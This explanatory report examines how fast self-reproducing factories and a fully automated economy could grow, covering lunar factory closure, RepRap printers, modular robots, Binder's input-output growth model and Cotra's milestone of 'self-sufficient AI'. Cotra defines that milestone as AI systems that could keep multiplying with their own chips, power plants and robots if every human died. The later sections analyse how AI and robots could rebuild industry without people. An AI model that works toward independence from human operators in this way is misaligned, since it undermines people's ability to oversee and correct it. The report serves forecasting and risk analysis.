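The lunar factory would use aluminium wire, insulated with spun basalt, because lunar soil contains very little copper. The soil is 6.8% aluminium but has only about 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the study assumed that the factory would recover 93% of each element. If copper made up 1% of the machinery, each kilogram of machinery would require about 750 kg of soil. If aluminium made up 10%, each kilogram would require only 1.6 kg of soil.

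The study's model of American industry uses 84 elements, while the lunar design needs only 18. For full closure, a factory using all 84 would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram of machinery, compared with 45 kg for the lunar design. In every case the study considered, 90% closure would take only 2 to 14 kg. Going from 90% to full closure therefore multiplies the amount of digging by between ten and a thousand.

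Other parts are hard to make because they must be precise. Earlier studies of space manufacturing concluded that a factory could make 90 to 96% of what it needed. The rest, which engineers called "vitamin parts", included chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. These are light enough to ship from Earth, but making them takes heavy, complicated machinery. Those studies covered factories that didn't have to reproduce themselves, so a self-reproducing factory might make a smaller share of what it needs.

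Measuring a factory's self-sufficiency as a percentage of mass makes it look closer to independence than it is, because a chip may be a tiny share of a robot's mass but takes a whole chip factory to make.

### How long a stock of imports lasts

A factory that makes 96% of its own mass must import 40 kg for every tonne of new machinery. The amount it can build from a fixed stock is

new machinery = stock of imports / (1 − closure),

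so 10 tonnes of imports allow 10 / 0.04 = 250 tonnes of new machinery. At 90% closure, the same stock allows 100 tonnes, and at 99% it allows 1,000.

A 100-tonne seed that doubled every working year would build 100 tonnes in its first year of production. Its remaining imports would be enough to build another 150 tonnes, and they would run out nine months later. Starting with ten times the stock of imports would extend growth by less than three years. Because production keeps doubling, raising closure or resupplying regularly matters much more than starting with a bigger stock.

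The same arithmetic applies to repair once supplies stop. Suppose the factory stays at 100 tonnes, a tenth of its mass wears out each year, and 4% of the worn parts are imported, as usual. It then needs 0.4 tonnes of imports a year, and the 10-tonne stock lasts 25 years. If it first grows to 300 tonnes, it uses 8 tonnes of imports for the new machinery and then needs 1.2 tonnes a year for repairs, so the remaining 2 tonnes run out after 20 months. A factory likely to lose its suppliers would last longer if it stopped growing early.

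The stock may not last even 25 years, because bearings usually wear out faster than frames. If 30% of the imported parts failed each year, the 100-tonne factory would use up its stock in just over eight years. Running out of any one essential part would also threaten the factory, however many tonnes of other parts remained. Salvaging working chips from broken machines would help, but the factory could not make new ones.

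### Raising closure one generation at a time

Later designers tried to avoid sending a complete factory to the Moon. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) proposed starting with only 7.7 tonnes of equipment, which couldn't reproduce itself. It would print cruder machines, two and a half times as heavy because of their poor alloys. Those machines would make better ones, and after six generations the lunar industry would supply everything it needed.

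Operators on Earth would control the first robots. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so each operator would work in a simulation of the scene while the robot copied the operator's movements. The robots would become more autonomous with each generation.

Electronics would be the last thing the industry stopped importing. The third generation would make 90% of its electronics by assembling circuit boards from imported chips. The share would rise to 95%, 99% and finally 100%, with chip production starting in the fifth generation. Going from 90% to 99% cuts the electronics imported per tonne of machinery by a factor of ten, so the industry can grow tenfold without increasing those imports. If the industry never made chips on the Moon, the mass of imported chips would grow exponentially along with it, and within a few decades launching them would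 cost too much.

In Metzger and colleagues' spreadsheet model, 12 tonnes launched over about 20 years lead to 156 tonnes of machinery with 60 humanoid robots. In a faster version, 41 tonnes lead to as much as 40,000 tonnes. The model excludes the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators. Its targets for local electronics are inputs, so it shows how useful chip production on the Moon would be but not whether robots could achieve it.

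The speed of the first step is also uncertain. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) recalculates how much the original eight printers could make. If each prints 0.5 kg an hour and runs 70% of the time, they produce 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. If each prints 0.1 kg an hour, runs 40% of the time and makes usable parts 80% of the time, they produce only 2.24 tonnes. The heavier second generation would weigh about 19 tonnes, so printing it would take about nine months in the first case and more than eight years in the second. Many of the original machines might wear out before then. Metzger and colleagues knew that printing was slow and suggested printing moulds and casting most of the parts.

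### Printers that print some of their own parts

On Earth, the RepRap project has produced a 3D printer that makes some of its own parts. The printer builds objects from layers of molten plastic, and its plans are freely available. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* describes how a prototype made most of its own printed parts, which Vik Olliver, a team member in New Zealand, then assembled into a machine. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated that about 4,500 of the printers existed after two and a half years.

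The printer makes 70% of its own parts, according to the project's website, RepRap. The plan was for later versions to print their own circuits, but not their chips. People supply the motors, chips and plastic, assemble the printer and repair it. The printer also lacks information closure, because its owner decides when to make another one.

Hackaday's *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (2016) reports that only a tiny fraction of 3D printer owners print parts for another printer, since a mass-produced one costs much less. Specialised factories make parts more cheaply than a machine that can make a bit of everything. That is a good reason not to build self-reproducing machines while suppliers exist, but it wouldn't apply to a factory that had lost its suppliers.

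### Robots that assemble themselves from spare modules

RepRap makes parts but can't assemble them. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots built at Columbia University that instead grow by attaching ready-made modules. The title is the paper's term for taking in useful parts and shedding broken ones.

Each module, called a Truss Link, is a 280-gram bar that can stretch from 28 to 43 cm and has a magnetic connector at each end. A single bar can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined together. The combined shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which increased the tetrahedron's speed on a 10-degree slope by about two-thirds.

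The robots also managed a simple repair. Bars are programmed to let go when their batteries run low. In the demonstration, a tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh bar and dropped the dead one, which rolled down the slope. The tetrahedron then toppled twice to get into position and lifted the new bar into place. In other tests, robots fell off a ledge, broke apart at their magnetic joints and reassembled themselves, though several attempts failed and some bars rolled out of reach.

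A person controlled the robots in every physical experiment, using a keyboard to move individual bars or start pre-written movements. The team made 37 attempts to fold the robots into a tetrahedron while it adjusted the course and the operator practised. After the last adjustment, the first success came on the sixth try. With the final set-up, one robot helped lift others into a tetrahedron in three of ten attempts.

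Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The six-bar shape formed in 44% of them, but no tetrahedra formed. The researchers argue that more runs would have produced tetrahedra. That may be true, but a human operator's successes are weak evidence of how often random movements would work.

People supplied every bar complete with motors, electronics, magnets and batteries, at a material cost of more than $200 each. The definition of robot metabolism allows this, since it requires only that the robots assemble themselves without other machines' help. Replacing a whole module is useful because the robot doesn't have to diagnose the fault inside it. But each replacement uses up a spare, and once the spares are gone, repairs can't continue without a factory to make more.

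### How small could a closed factory be?

People who think full closure is feasible can point to the world economy, whose machines and workers already make every kind of machine in use. NASA also argues that because there are finitely many kinds of part, a finite set of machines can make them all. That is correct, but the set could be as large as the present economy.

Simplification is a better reason for optimism. A factory that only has to keep itself going can use heavy frames, slow motors, a few common metals and parts too poor to sell. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) favours this approach and describes a lunar industry that uses common minerals and recycles its chemicals. Asteroids would supply the materials the Moon lacks, and nuclear reactors would provide power through the lunar night. Metzger and colleagues likewise expect the first lunar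 chips to be cruder than those from Earth but good enough for machines on the Moon. If simpler parts also need simpler tools, the missing machines could become few enough for one site.

The opposing argument starts from those tools. Alex Ellery, who favours the idea, accepts in *Are self replicating machines feasible* that the factory must make every component and every tool that makes the components. A machine that produces pure silicon needs pumps, seals, heaters and measuring instruments, and each of these needs other machines to make it. Many of these machines would be idle most of the time if they served only one factory, so it makes sense for many factories to share them. Metzger and colleagues avoid the term "self-replicator" for this reason. They expect a network of specialised sites, with perhaps one laboratory making chips for the whole Moon, and compare it to a biological species,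 which can reproduce only with the support of many other species.

China's lack of domestically made EUV scanners supports this side, but China was trying to match the world's best chips, and a closed factory might not need chips that advanced. NASA left open how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, and nobody has built a closed factory that would settle the question.

The answer probably depends most on how capable the factory's computers must be. NASA estimated that they would have to store about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory stick. Storing the plans is much easier than dealing with a jammed brake or an unfamiliar defect. If simple programs can run the factory, it could use chips like those of the 1980s, which take far simpler machinery to make, and it might fit on one large site. If it needs AI as capable as today's best models, it must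 either make advanced chips or use enormous numbers of old ones and build the power plants to run them. Either way, it would need much of the industry it was supposed to replace.

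## How fast a fully automated economy could renew itself

If a factory that makes everything it needs would have to include much of present-day industry, the relevant question is how fast industry as a whole could reproduce itself. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, Damon Binder uses American government statistics to estimate how quickly the economy's machines, buildings and power plants could produce more of the same if robots and AI did all the work.

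Binder, who posts as djbinder, works mainly on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and has a doctorate in physics. He published the series on a forum, and it is not peer-reviewed. He credits Anthropic's Claude models with helping on every aspect of it, and warns that the appendices, which hold the equations and much of the data, are less polished because he wrote them with heavy AI assistance. In August 2026 he summarised the series for general readers in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

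### From purchases to a growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and the newest detailed American tables cover 2017. Dividing an industry's purchases by its output gives the amount of each input per dollar of output, such as the value of the steel in a dollar's worth of cars. Other tables record the machines and buildings that each industry holds (its capital) and how fast they wear out.

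John von Neumann, who also devised the self-copying machine, worked out how fast an economy with fixed recipes can grow. If households consume nothing, each industry's yearly output has three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + g × capital stock.

The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g at which this balance holds for every industry at once. Only one mix of industries can sustain it, so an economy with too many shops and too few foundries has to shift toward foundries before it can grow that fast.

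Two industries are enough to show the calculation. Suppose making $1 of machines uses up $0.40 of materials and requires $1 of machines in the factory. Making $1 of materials uses up $0.20 of materials and requires $2 of machines in mines, smelters and power plants. Machines wear out at 10% a year.

If the factories make $100 of machines a year, they use up $40 of materials. The materials industry has to supply that and its own needs, so its output m must satisfy

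m = 40 + 0.2 × m, which gives m = 50.

The two industries together then need 100 × 1 + 50 × 2 = $200 of machines. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 enlarge the stock, so

g = 80 / 200 = 0.4 a year.

At that rate the economy doubles every 0.693 / 0.4 = 1.7 years.

Now suppose that nobody maintains the machines properly and 60% wear out each year. The economy needs $120 of replacements but makes only $100 of machines, so g is −0.1 and the stock halves about every seven years. At a wear rate of 50%, g is zero, so the economy replaces what it loses but could never recover from a fire or a flood. A machine economy can therefore sustain itself only if g is above zero, and if g is below zero it shrinks, however large it is at the start.

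The calculation also assumes full closure. If the machines needed a chip that neither industry could make, production of new machines would stop when the chips ran out. The stock of machines would then shrink by 10% a year, even at the original wear rate.

### 398 industries without workers

Binder does the same calculation with 398 American industries and about $34 trillion of capital, including roads, water systems and public power plants. He keeps 2017 production methods and adds two industries, one that builds robots and one that runs data centres. Their products replace all human labour.

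He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. A robot working around the clock at a human wage of $30 an hour would do about $263,000 of work a year, enough to cover the cost of its body in six weeks. He bases the cost of computing on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing power matches a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight GPUs could replace about 130 workers, and it costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre. The computing cost is the least certain, because plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000.

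The result depends on how many hours the plants run. At their present hours, g would be 0.56 a year. In Binder's central case, the plants run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance, and g would be 0.788. The economy would then double in 0.693 / 0.788 = 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months.

The actual American economy takes decades to double because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder adds that building factories faster would be pointless today because nobody would be available to staff them. In an economy growing at its maximum rate, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. Robots would make up only 1.4%.

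### What would slow it down

The table gives some of Binder's results for plants that run day and night. The doubling times follow from the growth rates.

| Case | Growth rate (a year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robot bodies and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Mines and wells need five times as much capital | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Mines and wells need twenty times as much capital | 0.17 | 50 months |
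| All electricity from nuclear plants, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| All electricity from solar panels with four-hour batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Six-month delay for equipment, two years for buildings | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Mining capital doubled, one-month delay for equipment, six months for buildings | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

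Robots and computing are such a small part of the economy's capital that they could cost far more than Binder expects without stopping growth. Declining ore quality matters even less. Copper ore mined today contains about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900, and Binder expects the decline to continue. But mining metals takes so little of the economy's capital that realistic increases in its cost lower g by only about 0.02.

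Oil is a bigger problem. By Binder's count, people have already extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion are still recoverable. Doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so there is enough for one doubling but probably not for two. At the central growth rate, the economy would have less than two years to start running on other energy sources. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning so much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. The nuclear and solar rows show that an electrified economy could still grow, at about two-thirds of the speed or slightly less.

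Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. If a machine takes a year to install, the economy has to build it a year early, when its factories are smaller. In the two-industry example, a one-year delay for every machine changes the condition to

(g + 0.1) × exp(g) = 0.5,

which lowers g from 0.4 to about 0.28. The effect limits itself, because slower growth makes waiting less costly. No delay of this kind can push g below zero on its own.

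All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder also modelled the changeover from today's mix, using a simpler model with 71 industries. Electricity output would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. Machine tools would be scarce at first, so prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might hire more people for a while.

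### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

A year earlier, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimated a similar speed using cruder methods in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They describe growth in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system can watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work would double it again. They round the total to a tenfold increase. This economy could produce far more than today's, but it could still stop within days if its people disappeared, even though AI was already making most of the decisions.

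In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar expect a network of factories that make parts for one another's machines, rather than individual robots that copy themselves. Metzger and colleagues expect the same kind of network on the Moon. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. Smaller machines should reproduce faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms.

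For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (printed as billions in the note). At that rate, manufacturers would need about two years to produce the value of their own capital. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could cut this to a year or less.

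Their other method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots also requires new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive. That raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one. Their final estimate for the real world is "the order of a few years", which is more cautious than either calculation.

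The agreement with Binder's result is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the first method, and Arnscheidt also did early work for Binder's series. Binder's calculation is better because it includes the supply chain back through mines and power plants, whereas the ratio of value to capital covers only manufacturing.

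Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, until the number of robots doubles in days or weeks. Part of their evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But a rat finds its food ready-made, much as von Neumann's first machine found finished parts, so its rate of reproduction is a poor guide to how fast an industry could reproduce its mines and chip factories. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow-improving kind of machine or building could hold back the rest.

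### Chips, batteries and trade

The first concern readers raised about *The AI Industrial Explosion* was chip supply. One commenter thought that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building a bigger chip industry. Simple arithmetic supports his point about lead times. If a chip factory took three years to build, an economy growing at 0.788 a year would have to start building about exp(0.788 × 3) = 11 times as much chip-making capacity as it needed at the time. The economy could spare the resources for this because chip-making is a small share of output.

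The commenter still questioned whether extra spending could speed up such a complicated industry. One reason for doubt, given in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, is that engineers learn how defects arise only by running real wafers, however good their analysis is. Binder conceded that he had not examined chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. A table in dollars treats the machinery industry as able to make more of any machine if it gets more inputs, and ASML's scanners are the clearest case where that could be wrong for years. Another commenter suggested that older types of chip would be much easier to scale up, but AI would need far more of them.

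Binder agreed with his critic that four hours of storage can't carry a solar-powered economy through a cloudy week, and that more batteries could be expensive. The solar figure in the table is therefore too optimistic for a grid that runs only on solar. The nuclear figure doesn't depend on batteries in this way, but it leaves out transmission and backup plants.

Binder's model assumes a closed economy with no trade, but American factories use many imported parts and machines. It in effect assumes that American industries could make these things as cheaply as they make similar goods now. An appendix partly addresses this by repeating the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data and treating labour as free. Without Britain and Ireland, whose figures Binder considers unreliable, the results range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. When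 a reader asked about China, Binder said he had found no reliable data but expected somewhat faster growth there.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the American result is a statistical accident. But all these countries import machines too, so the figures don't show that a country could manage alone. They are more convincing as estimates for the world economy, or for a large group of countries that together make every essential machine.

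### Robots that can already do every job

Binder's growth rates assume that machines can already do every task in the industries involved, including repair. Fukushima's jammed brake and the data centre robots still on trial show that today's machines are far from this. Vasco Grilo, who shared a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), wrote that the analyses show such growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

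The wear rates in the model also depend on good repair, because they come from the ages at which American firms retire machines and buildings that people have maintained. Equipment typically wears out at 10 to 20% a year and structures at 2 to 4%. Each makes up about half of the capital, so the average is roughly 9%. Adding this to the growth rate, g, of 0.788 gives about 0.88, the wear rate at which growth would fall to zero. This is nearly ten times the average wear rate, so the economy could probably still sustain itself if robots could do every repair but did them badly.

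A repair that robots can't do at all is much more dangerous. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This is a good argument for an economy with people in it, but if everyone had died, nobody could do the twentieth task. If that task were essential to making chips or restarting power plants, g would be negative, even if robots did the other 95% of the work extremely well.

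### Starting after the operators have gone

The model also begins with an economy that is intact and running. A growth rate measured over years does not describe the first week after a catastrophe, when the grid would probably fail within about a day and data centres would lose power soon afterwards. To restart the power plants, robots would need electricity and working computers to direct them. An economy with a high g could therefore still be unable to restart.

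The machines' task would be easier in one respect without people, because the machines would not have to heat homes or grow food. Household consumption would be zero, as in Binder's fastest cases.

If machines did keep part of industry running, its size would matter surprisingly little. Suppose that they held on to 1% of the economy's capital and it grew at the central rate. It would return to the original size in

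ln(100) / 0.788 = 5.8 years.

If only 0.1% of the economy survived, regrowing the rest would take 8.8 years. Construction delays and poor repairs might double or triple recovery times. But the surviving part would have to include every essential kind of machine, in roughly the right proportions, along with the robots and computers to run them. Even if half the economy survived, it would shrink as its old chips failed if it had no way to make new ones, unless the machines could rebuild a chip industry in time.

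## How soon could AI systems do without people?

Binder's model requires robots that can do every job. Forecasts of when such robots will exist differ by decades, even among people who expect AI software to keep improving quickly. Most of the disagreement is about physical work.

### A milestone that depends on deployment

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines a milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (5 January 2026). She calls AI self-sufficient once a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

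The word "indefinitely" makes this very demanding. At first, the systems could multiply by making their software efficient enough to run more copies on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build data centres and power plants. They would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Binder's model keeps the production methods of 2017, whereas Cotra's AI population would have to invent new ones.

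AI systems would need to be deployed as well as capable. Suppose they could run a power plant through robots, but people still did the work because nobody had installed the robots. If everyone died, the grid would probably fail within about a day, long before the AI systems could build any robots. Cotra sees the deployment requirement as an advantage of her definition. She expects companies to automate chip and power production as soon as AI can handle it, and thinks that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future. In Planned Obsolescence she argues that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by a couple of years at most, partly because AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. That estimate seems optimistic for a supply chain in which ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers.

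Cotra prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that equals or beats people at nearly all mental tasks. The term has become so loose that some people apply it to existing models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she recalls a panel in New York whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, yet eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra questioned some of them, they fell back on a weaker definition of AGI. Her preferred milestone is harder to weaken in this way because it concerns what would happen if everyone died.

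### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

Cotra expects AI in the early 2030s to beat the best human experts at anything a person can do remotely on a computer. Such AI could direct people to build robots for it, and within perhaps a year or two the robots could be doing all the work of making more chips and robots. Lee accepts that the software might be good enough within ten years but doubts there would be enough good robots for it to control. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired machines.

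Both forecasts are personal judgements, and neither comes from a model. The reasons behind them are easier to test.

### Brains or bodies?

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because their control software is poor. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it.

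One way to separate the two explanations is to let a person and a program control the same robot. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) did this with a robot arm that used a simple two-fingered gripper to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The best of four publicly available AI models took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the arm remotely. Because the hardware was the same, the gap must come mostly from control.

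That supports Cotra's view. So does Karol Hausman's remark, in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, that more than a decade ago robots could already clean a whole house if a person operated them. Hausman co-founded the robot software company Physical Intelligence, so he has a commercial interest in the view that software is the bottleneck.

But moving spoons takes little dexterity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that the huge sums now going into training humanoids will not make them dexterous. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the Asterisk debate, one of his reasons is that robots lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so they can't collect the data they would need to learn from. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could combine pressure sensors with other kinds, as driverless cars add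 lidar and radar to cameras.

Makers of robot hands disagree about how ready their products are. A founder of Kyber Labs told technology podcaster Koetsier that no robot hands are doing routine work, and that the best ones cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and break constantly. In China, AgiLink has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands and sells one with touch sensing over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, and a production count does not show how long the hands last in use. Progress is difficult, according to It Can Think's *Robot Hands Are Getting Better*, because designers have to trade strength, size, precision, price and robustness against one another, while a human hand does well on nearly all of them.

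A self-sufficient AI population might not need such good hands. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. SoftBank's cable-free server rack is a step toward this. But redesign takes time, and the robots would meanwhile have to repair machines designed for human fingers.

### Robot control in late 2026

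On 25 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark in which nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated Unitree G1, the humanoid robot that Liu and colleagues used to operate electrical switches. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts and scoring 71 out of 100 with partial credit. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 46.

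All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without moving any packages. But none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever the robot moved a box to a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms instead of gripping it. The simulated hands had three fingers, so these failures could come from the software, the hands or both. A person would have to try the same tasks with the same simulated robot to find out which.

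Laurente-Ticong also describes a test by the evaluator Robocurve, in which Astra controlled real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With new software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded every time, typically in four minutes. The average computing cost per attempt fell from $164 to under $13. For $13, an employer could pay a person $30 an hour to work on the bottles for 25 minutes. Still, the improvement required no new AI model or robot, which suggests that better engineering alone could bring further gains.

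Models trained specifically for robots have different strengths from general-purpose models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how GPT-6 Astra briefly topped a benchmark called RoboDojo. It did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised models showed the opposite pattern. Combining the two kinds of model could plausibly work better than using either alone.

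In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced that outside developers could use the company's latest models. Developers upload data from their own robots and tasks, and the company's service adapts a model to them. General models reduce the work of automating each new task, but people still have to collect examples. A self-sufficient AI population would need robots that could learn an unfamiliar repair without people supplying examples.

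Public tests may understate what the best robots can do, because hardly any independent researchers have tested the leading American companies' models. These companies publish impressive videos, but they choose which ones to release.

### From thousands of robots to millions

Even if software made robots useful, factories would still have to build them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots a year the world could be making at the end of 2030 if demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027.

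| Robot type | Output in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Plausible yearly output by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 300 to 500 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | no final estimate |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no final estimate |

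Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable and more than 15 million unlikely. They compare the jump in demand to wartime. American fighter aircraft production grew by 25% a year before the Second World War mobilisation and by 180% a year during it.

Most of the delay comes from building factories and obtaining scarce parts. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, and the world makes about three million of those a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow by a factor of 10 to 30 if demand soared. Finding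 workers would be a smaller problem, since factories making ten million humanoids a year would need only about 40,000 to 120,000 people.

Suppose humanoid output reached ten million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year. The total built after that would pass 100 million in about three years and a billion in about six. If output stayed at ten million a year, building 100 million would take ten years. The low end of Lee's range therefore fits within Cotra's ten years, but only if robots become useful enough to set off the boom by about the start of 2030. Cotra thinks a few million bodies might be enough, which would leave more time. The study also leaves out robots helping to build more robots, so production could grow faster later.

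Output of humanoid robots grew quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments matched the third quarter's, the year's total would be about 54,000, more than three times the estimate for 2025. China alone expects to make over 100,000 this year, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, though that forecast may cover more kinds of robot. Counts vary even for single companies. AgiBot, the largest maker, reported 9,700 shipments for the first half of the year in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), while another research firm counted about 8,400.

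Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 figures are some evidence that he was, but they are weaker than they look because growth came mainly from robots in shops, amusement parks and public transport. Industrial use was still mostly experimental, so the growth shows that companies can manufacture humanoids but not that the robots can run a factory.

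### How long the robots keep working

Lee's other main concern is repair. He imagines a robot that works for a week before an elbow motor wears out and its owner has to send it back to the factory. A company could not make money with such a machine, whereas a human body can work for decades.

*Introducing PhAIL* explains that PhAIL measures how long a robot runs before it fails or a person has to help it. Arkhangelskiy's slides, *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), report about four minutes between human assists in April 2026. At that rate, an arm working day and night would need about 360 assists a day. If each took 30 seconds, one person could look after about nine arms. Without help, the typical arm would soon get stuck.

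Most of these stoppages are probably control errors, such as dropped items, so better software could eliminate many of them on every arm at once. It would not repair worn motors, and even well-designed robots can have physical faults that take time to find. Understanding Robots reports that some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position.

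Weekly breakdowns would matter less if robots could repair each other. If each breakdown took another robot eight hours to fix, repairs would take only about 5% of the robots' working time. Replacement parts would be a bigger problem. If 100 million robots each wore out one reducer a week, they would need 5.2 billion reducers a year, about 300 times current world production.

Durability also limits how large the humanoid population can grow. Factories making ten million humanoids a year could sustain only 20 million if each robot lasted two years, but 100 million if each lasted ten. Shipment figures alone are therefore a poor guide to how close self-sufficiency is.

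### Why robots spread slowly

Lee bases much of his scepticism on delivery robots and driverless taxis. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where the company Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability problems, maintenance work and thin profits.

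Waymo followed a similar path. Its software handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, Lee says, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build more of them and get permission to run them in new cities.

Such cases count against Cotra's ten years, but they may exaggerate the delay. Taxis and delivery robots move among the public, so an accident can hurt a stranger and prompt regulators to intervene. A chip factory can keep people out, and because AI chips are so profitable, its owner has more reason than a delivery firm to pay for automation. But the AI supply chain also includes mines, ports, forests and power lines, where conditions are closer to those on a city street.

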